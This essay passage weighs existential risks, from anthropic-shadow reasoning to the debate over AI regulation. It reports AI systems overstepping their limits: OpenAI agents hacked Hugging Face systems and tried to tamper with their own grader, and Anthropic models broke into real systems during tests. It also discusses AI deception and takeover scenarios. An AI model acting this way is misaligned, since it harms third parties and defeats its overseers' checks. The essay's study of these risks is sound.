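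Nielsen disputes the argument that if destroying everything were easy, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen replies that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter, whereas someone who understands the science can search in the right place. This is a good reply, but Nielsen also notes that people will never discover most possible technologies. A devastating invention could be possible and still never be made, so its mere possibility is not enough to establish Bostrom's hypothesis.

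Nielsen agrees that Bostrom's remedy is extreme, and would consider it only if the hypothesis were very likely and a catastrophic technology were about to arrive. Nielsen suspects there are other solutions, but also asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plots while protecting freedom at least as well as present rights do. Governments have developed most existing surveillance with little outside oversight, so it could probably be much better. But Nielsen does not offer a design, and a later government might still remove the safeguards.

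### What a clean record shows

Physicists have argued that particle accelerators are safe because the earth and the moon have survived about 4.5 billion years of cosmic ray collisions at much higher energies. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) reject this argument in *Anthropic Shadow*. If such a collision had destroyed the earth, nobody would be here to notice, so they consider the earth's survival useless for estimating the risk. They use "anthropic shadow" for the disasters that people cannot find in their past because those disasters would have prevented them from existing.

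For example, imagine 1,000 safe worlds, where the chance of extinction is 1% per century, and 1,000 dangerous worlds, where it is 50%. After five centuries, about 951 of the safe worlds and 31 of the dangerous ones still have inhabitants. All 982 have the same record of no extinctions, so people in the 31 dangerous worlds cannot tell from it that they are in danger, and may well conclude that they are safe.

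Ćirković and colleagues show that the bias also affects disasters that people sometimes survive. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in a certain period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 worlds, 500 have no eruption, and humanity survives in 50 of the other 500. So only 50 of the 550 worlds where humanity survives, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high.

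The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should correct their estimates for it. The calculation shows what survivors will see if the risk is known, but real survivors have to infer the risk from what they see. In the first example, 951 of the 982 surviving worlds are safe, so someone who was undecided at the start should be about 97% sure, after five centuries, of living in a safe world.

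The same is true of eruptions. Let p be the chance of an eruption in each period, and q the chance of surviving one. The probability of a particular history in which people survive k eruptions in n periods is

(pq)ᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = qᵏ × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The deadliness of the eruptions affects only qᵏ, which is the same for every value of p, so it doesn't change which value fits the record best. That value is k/n, the observed frequency. A history of one survived eruption in eleven periods is about 72 times as likely if p is 1/11 as if p is 1/2, however deadly eruptions are. Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than p predicts, but worlds with a higher p also have fewer survivors, and the two effects cancel out.

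Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the earth. Her existence doesn't depend on what happens here, so she can clearly treat a long history without extinction as evidence that the risk is low. People on earth have the same evidence, so they should draw the same conclusion.

Toby Crisford makes a similar argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), using a Russian roulette example. One gun fires 999 times out of 1,000, and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives, but must then play again. Before the first round, the chance of surviving both rounds is about 50% if the player keeps the same gun throughout. It is about one in 1,000 if the player switches, because the player will use the dangerous gun once. So a player who claims to have learned nothing from surviving will make a terrible decision.

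The disagreement is about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence. One defense of the shadow is that people were bound to find themselves alive, and so learn nothing from it. Crisford found one other way to make the argument work. It assumes that there are very many inhabited planets, and that people should think of themselves as random members of a narrow group, or "reference class", made up of observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history. It is hard to see why this class is the right one, and Bostrom himself has argued that people should distrust conclusions that depend heavily on the choice. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, a paper about life elsewhere in the universe, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) find that the choice makes no substantive difference in their method as long as the class is large enough. This finding doesn't help an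 argument that needs a narrow class.

Thomas and Crisford seem to be right, but the dispute sometimes makes little practical difference. Thomas considers estimates of how often vacuum decay occurs, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would destroy everything in its path. Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the anthropic shadow by using the date when the earth formed, and concluded that such events happen on average no more than once every 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets a figure of 4.5 billion years from survival alone.

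Even if survival is evidence that a risk was low, it doesn't show why the risk was low. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* describes one civilisation that deflects incoming asteroids and another that does nothing. As long as no asteroid hits the second, both will think their strategy has worked.

Gaps in the record are most worrying when a catastrophe would leave nobody to record it and there is no independent evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids near the earth and look for exploding stars in other galaxies, so they don't have to rely on the earth's own history. Near misses and smaller accidents can provide similar evidence about human technologies. Some people would probably survive a full-scale nuclear war and could record it, so a lack of survivors can't alone explain why there is no such war in the record.

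### When a danger grows faster than people learn

A series of limited measures can fail to contain a danger even if each measure works. Suppose people need five years to agree on a measure and carry it out, and each measure halves the danger. After 20 years and four measures, a danger that would otherwise double every ten years has fallen to a quarter of its original size, but one that would otherwise double every two years has grown to 64 times its original size. Measures that halve a danger reduce it over time only if people complete each one in less time than the danger takes to double.

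Governments often take much longer than five years. Rich countries stopped producing most CFCs 22 years after the first warning, and a danger that doubled every two years would have grown about 2,000-fold in that time. Bostrom points out that international agreements take time to explain, negotiate and set up, and that one country may change its mind while others are still joining. A danger could even become obvious only after the date when protection must be ready, if people can plausibly deny it until then.

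But governments can sometimes act quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, because it was a small measure that both wanted. People can also change how quickly a danger develops. Bostrom recommends slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) cautions that the human ability to share knowledge quickly helps people manage dangers but also helps dangerous technologies spread.

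To show that a danger is too fast to handle step by step, one would have to measure how quickly it is growing and compare that with how long governments have taken to deal with similar problems. A few years of rapid growth do not show that it will continue, as the population forecasts of the 1960s demonstrate. It also matters whether people can repair the damage. A computer virus can spread around the world in hours, far faster than governments can pass a law, but people can usually clean up afterwards and fix the flaw that let it in.

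### When many people have the means

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose that each holder of some devastating weapon has one chance in 10,000 of using it in a given year, independently of the others. With nine holders, the chance that someone uses it is about 0.09% a year. With 1,000 holders it is about 10%, and with 10,000 it is 63%. A level of restraint that keeps the risk low among nine states would therefore not keep it low among thousands of people.

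Threats of punishment would not stop everyone either. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the penalty. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. His figure is a guess, but such people exist. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

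The more damage each use of a technology does, the fewer people need access to it before civilisation is in danger. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five people with some training could make in a year. If it were a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it were a germ that could kill billions of people after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one group would need to succeed.

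Someone can know how to make a weapon and still be unable to make it. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. But the bomb needed plutonium, which governments guard and which is hard to produce. As long as a weapon depends on something scarce, governments can concentrate on controlling it, and limited measures have a reasonable chance of working.

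Researchers therefore need evidence on how many people could cause mass destruction and whether that number is rising. They could track the money, skill and materials an attack requires, how often groups have tried, and how quickly defences are improving. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical that small groups were becoming more dangerous. He had yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that policies designed around extreme but very unlikely events may turn out badly.

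Hanson is right to ask for data, but records of past attacks would do little to help predict a single discovery that suddenly made mass destruction easy, which is what Bostrom fears most. The best evidence of that danger would be a working recipe that used only common materials, and nobody could safely publish it.

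## The dispute over artificial intelligence

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which would far outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking. Some researchers fear that people would lose control of it and that everyone might die. Others think governments should handle AI much as they have handled earlier technologies, with limited measures that they revise as they learn. Most people on both sides accept that AI can do serious harm, but they disagree about how quickly it will become dangerous and whether people would survive their first big mistake with it.

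### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a full case for handling AI by ordinary means in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that this "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They don't use "normal" to mean unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

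Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on how technologies spread. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and other organisations then decide whether to use them. A hospital, for example, might spend years working out how to use a finished program safely. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would leave people time to find problems and correct them.

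For catastrophic risks, "AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, as Wildavsky usually did. It also argues that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. It warns that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, similarly prefers measures that would be useful in any future. Repairing the software that runs hospitals and power grids, for example, helps whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI system that has escaped control, so work can start without settling the forecasting dispute. But such measures can still be far from enough in the worst case.

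The expectation of slow change also has a weak point, which is that caution in institutions such as hospitals does not slow AI companies' use of their own models. These companies can use their models immediately, and they use them to build better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do, examines this process at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

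Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Other METR results fit the slower view better. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but less well when success is hard to define. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised. If research depends heavily on this kind of judgement, AI may speed it up less than its programming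 results suggest.

### Earlier alarms and Pinker's objections

John Mueller sees AI as the latest in a series of fears. He writes that after the Cold War, alarmists turned to the rise of Japan, then China, then international terrorism, and were finally "left with AI". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) similarly lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming before AI.

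These lists are a good reason to be suspicious of any new prophecy of doom. But they mix forecasts that were wrong with dangers that people worked hard to reduce. Mueller also quotes with approval a New York Times editorial arguing that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." A society needs a reason to make that decision, and a warning can provide one.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more specific case in two essays addressed to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In the first, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". One of his main arguments is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to people to machines. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly. It can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting,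 so even a very fast thinker would have to wait for a slow experiment to finish.

The second essay, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write. In one of its endings, an AI system kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker points out that the authors' most likely year at publication was 2027, which was about six weeks away when he wrote. This weakens the forecast less than it seems to, because the authors' median dates were later, and a quiet 2027 would not rule out killings in 2030. Mowshowitz thinks, based on METR's findings, that progress is several months ahead of the scenario.

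Pinker has also objected to the length of the argument. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him complaining that people who fear AI add "one dubious assumption after another". Long arguments do deserve suspicion. If an argument needs five assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has only a 3% chance. But if each has an 80% chance, the conclusion has a 33% chance, which is the top of the range Alexander has given for human extinction by AI. So the number of assumptions matters much less than how doubtful each one is. The same disaster may also be possible in other ways.

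Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both worry about the effects of such forecasts. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI already does harm and poses many real risks, but thinks that constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse. A few cases can't easily establish that effect. In April 2026 someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but one crime is poor evidence of how most worried people behave, whatever its motive.

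### Why the first failure might be final

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, has argued for years that trial and error will fail for superintelligence. Its best-known researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made the case for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Developers train an AI system until it behaves well in tests, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and it may behave differently elsewhere. As long as the system is weak, people can find the difference, shut the system down and retrain it. A system that could overpower everyone could stop them from doing this. Methods for controlling it would therefore have to work the first time anyone used them on a system that strong, and developers could test them beforehand only on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space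 probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch.

One reply is that AI improves gradually. Each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, so people might see small failures and fix the causes before large ones became possible. But gradual improvement can still take a system past the point where people can stop it, and they may not know where that point is. They would need to be confident that whatever worked just before that point would still work just after it.

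Anthropic's chief executive is more confident that researchers can learn from weaker systems how to control stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He compares research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because they were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger models.

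Nobody has shown how well these lessons will carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a method's success with weaker systems would not prove that it was safe. But they would need much more than that to show that failure is nearly certain, as their book's title implies.

### A trend that sceptics kept calling finished

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander (2026) answers Pinker's argument about intelligence mainly by pointing to the progress of AI models so far. GPT-6, OpenAI's recent model, is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and Alexander expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent still. He thinks his argument requires only this.

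According to Alexander, Pinker has doubted further progress in AI since about the time of GPT-2, in 2019. In 2022 they joined a debate that included a problem Marcus had found: if someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, how many are there? GPT-3 could get this wrong. Alexander predicted that later versions would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could answer the question. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems could not work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". By October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow.

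Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good argument that it will do so just below human ability. It is very hard to tell from early growth where the ceiling is. Population forecasters in the 1960s wrongly assumed that growth would continue, while sceptics about AI have repeatedly made the opposite mistake of assuming that progress was about to stop.

He also defends the idea of general intelligence. Researchers find that rats and primates good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Across generations of AI, the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills.

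The trend is strong evidence against the claim that AI is about to stop improving, but it doesn't address all of Pinker's argument. An AI system could surpass people at most tasks and still need slow experiments to learn some things. A more capable system would not necessarily be hostile, and it might help people control other systems. The trend makes it more likely that people will have to deal with superintelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen then.

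### Losing control through sensible steps

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could also lose control without any sudden failure. It says that governments and companies serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. As AI took over more of these roles, that need would weaken, and so would people's influence.

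Each step in handing decisions to AI could be reasonable. A company that lets AI approve its loans may save money and make fewer mistakes, and its competitors will then feel pressure to do the same. If people handed over a twentieth of their remaining decisions every year, they would make about 36% of their original decisions after 20 years and about 13% after 40, yet no single year would seem like the time to stop.

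This argument is a particular problem for people who trust small steps, because the small steps are the danger. Popper's method relies on someone noticing that a change has done harm, but most of these changes would do good at first. Still, the argument assumes that people will fail to keep a right of veto, which they could write into law. People have often regulated useful technologies, and a slow loss of control would give them more time to do so than a sudden one.

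Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, now share part of this worry. They have warned that even if people built perfectly obedient AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

### An undecided mathematician

The British mathematician Timothy Gowers, a 1998 Fields medalist, has tried to judge the dispute from outside. He had long worried more about climate change than about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view, but he hopes to nudge some readers toward taking the problem seriously.

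Gowers thinks of the debate as layers. The first consists of objections that occur to almost everyone, the second of the standard replies, the third of answers to those replies, and so on. In January 2025 he told Yudkowsky in a recorded conversation that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill people, and that it was not clear that AI had any. He now thinks most of his arguments at the time belonged to the first layer. They might still be right, but anyone who uses them needs to answer the standard replies.

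Gowers agreed to advise a new institute on AI safety that his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was setting up. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, he notes, they would save more than eight million lives on average. Similar expected-value reasoning once led Bertrand Russell to threaten war, but Gowers uses it only to justify more research. The same calculation would also support much harsher measures if they lowered the risk by the same amount, so it cannot determine which measures go too far.

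Gowers admits that he avoided the subject for a long time. He feared that if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he would have to do something about it or be unable to look his young grandson in the face. A frightening forecast can therefore lead people to avoid the subject, without either adopting an extreme position or considering and rejecting one.

### The horizon has shrunk

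Von Neumann looked 25 years ahead in 1955, and China's population planners looked a century ahead. Many current warnings about AI concern the next three to ten years, and some concern next year.

Paul Christiano helped to invent a widely used method of training AI from human feedback, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In November he began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano defines a takeover as an event in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tries to stop them is as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

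Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the chance over three years near 50%, assuming that AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). Together, these estimates imply that the yearly risk is rising. A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so reaching 50% would require a risk of about 25% in each of the second and third years.

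Such forecasts will be tested much sooner than the old ones were, but only weakly. Suppose someone now thinks it equally likely that Christiano's 50% estimate is right and that there is no risk at all. After three safe years, that person should still give his estimate a one-in-three chance of being right. If the companies slow down because of his warning, three safe years will be even weaker evidence against it.

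*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's measurements of models' "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours, and METR finds that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

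At that rate, 27 hours would become about 270 after one year, or nearly seven working weeks. It would be more than a working year after two years and about 1,400 working years after five. By then the extrapolation is already hard to interpret, but someone who distrusts the five-year figure can still take the one-year figure seriously, and some of the warnings depend on only a year or two of further growth.

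Amodei's warning in September was of this kind. Earlier that year, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Amodei describes them as attacking targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

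Forecasts like these cover too short a period for the objection that the danger is too distant to think about. Sceptics can still argue that the forecasts are wrong, since short-range forecasts can also fail. In 2016, for example, Guy McPherson predicted that climate change would wipe out humanity within ten years. But Christiano's and Amodei's forecasts are closer to the present evidence than McPherson's was, and they do not depend on behaviour staying the same for a century.

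### From audits to a ban

The most modest proposals would only make it possible to slow AI development later. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for such a slowdown. Stan notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) that they did not ask for an immediate one. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

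By the end of November the companies' leaders wanted more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators who work inside each company. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. His "speed limit" would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. OpenAI's founders published *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. They want to keep building smarter AI, but would limit how capable it becomes relative to people and require proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold.

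The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He has a point, because a limit that evolves can be loosened until it no longer restrains anyone. But negotiators also made the limits in the Montreal Protocol easy to change, and governments used this to tighten them. It matters most who can change the limit and whether they can tighten it without the companies' consent.

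Other critics want a much longer delay. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that even if the 60- to 90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would postpone full automation of AI research by only about two months and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The effect may be this small partly because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Lifland's estimates have wide margins of error and come from a group that expects rapid progress, but they suggest that the speed limit is a mild measure.

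Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, because the United States' lead over China is too short for it to slow down alone for many years. If China refused, research would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He fears that China could otherwise steal a superintelligent system, and that American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw it going wrong (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

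In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most far-reaching restrictions in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. The magazine Reason argued in November that it would make existing AI systems illegal.

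Whether a pause counts as an extreme position depends partly on its length. A government can end a pause far more easily than it can undo a war, but some of the harm would be permanent, since people might die of diseases that AI could have helped cure. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure many others. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, which is a closing-window argument for continuing.

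### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that audits and assessments have fixed costs, which a giant company can spread over its few models but a small one cannot. He concludes that the rules would protect the companies that asked for them.

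In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander answers a cruder version of the charge, that the companies invented the danger. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before he worked in technology. Several people have left AI companies to give similar warnings, apparently giving up a great deal to do so. People can also have a financial interest in saying the danger is small. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with two researchers who are alarmed, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

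This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere people can still propose rules that benefit them. The details of the rules are better evidence about capture. An Anthropic draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Few small companies make models that could do that much harm, so this rule would mostly spare them. It would also rarely restrict Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for rules that blocked stricter state laws and shielded it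 from lawsuits.

### Do the five conditions hold?

Trial and error works only if people survive their errors, and so far they have survived their errors with AI. Even the attack that Amodei fears, though terrible, would leave a society able to learn from it. Whether people will continue to survive their errors as AI becomes more capable matters much more than the rest of the dispute. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, errors will become impossible to survive at some level of capability, perhaps without a clear sign. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will remain in control and will continue to survive their errors.

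The most encouraging part of the record is that harm has appeared early. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had accidentally left them connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Researchers can study these near misses in detail, which they cannot do with many of the near misses in the history of nuclear weapons. Christiano takes a darker view of them. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that recent months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad".

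Early warnings may also become harder to see. Amodei points out that models in 2023 were incapable of significant deception, and that today's are very different. If a system could hide its mistakes, people would lack the evidence they need to correct it. Companies can withhold evidence too, unless a law requires them to disclose it.

People are probably not learning fast enough. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and eleven weeks later VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. At METR's rate, the tasks AI could complete became about 60% longer in that time. The United States and the Soviet Union took about eight months to agree on a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and in eight months the tasks would become nearly five times as long. Longer tasks do not mean proportionally greater danger, and AI may also speed up safety research. But the comparison shows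 why a measure that slows AI could be worth more than its direct effect, since it gives every other measure more time to work.

Restrictions on AI are often easier to undo than the effects of not having them. Most of the moderate measures are easy to reverse. Congress could shorten a waiting period or repeal an audit requirement, though the companies that had adapted to it might object. But a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it and can run it on their own computers. Wide use also creates dependence, as it did with leaded petrol, and a business that has dismissed its staff cannot easily return to working without AI.

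The companies have the power to act, and many of their employees have a motive. VandeHei and Allen report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. But each company fears that its competitors will continue if it stops, and the accord the companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary.

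The US government could bind all the AI companies, but has done little. In June, a bipartisan bill proposed auditing the leading companies twice a year and freezing state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In September, President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Democrats will control both chambers from January and may pass a bill, but Stanton thinks the White House may respond coldly (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

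American law would not bind China. The two governments have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them avoid misunderstanding an accident, but neither has agreed to slow AI development.
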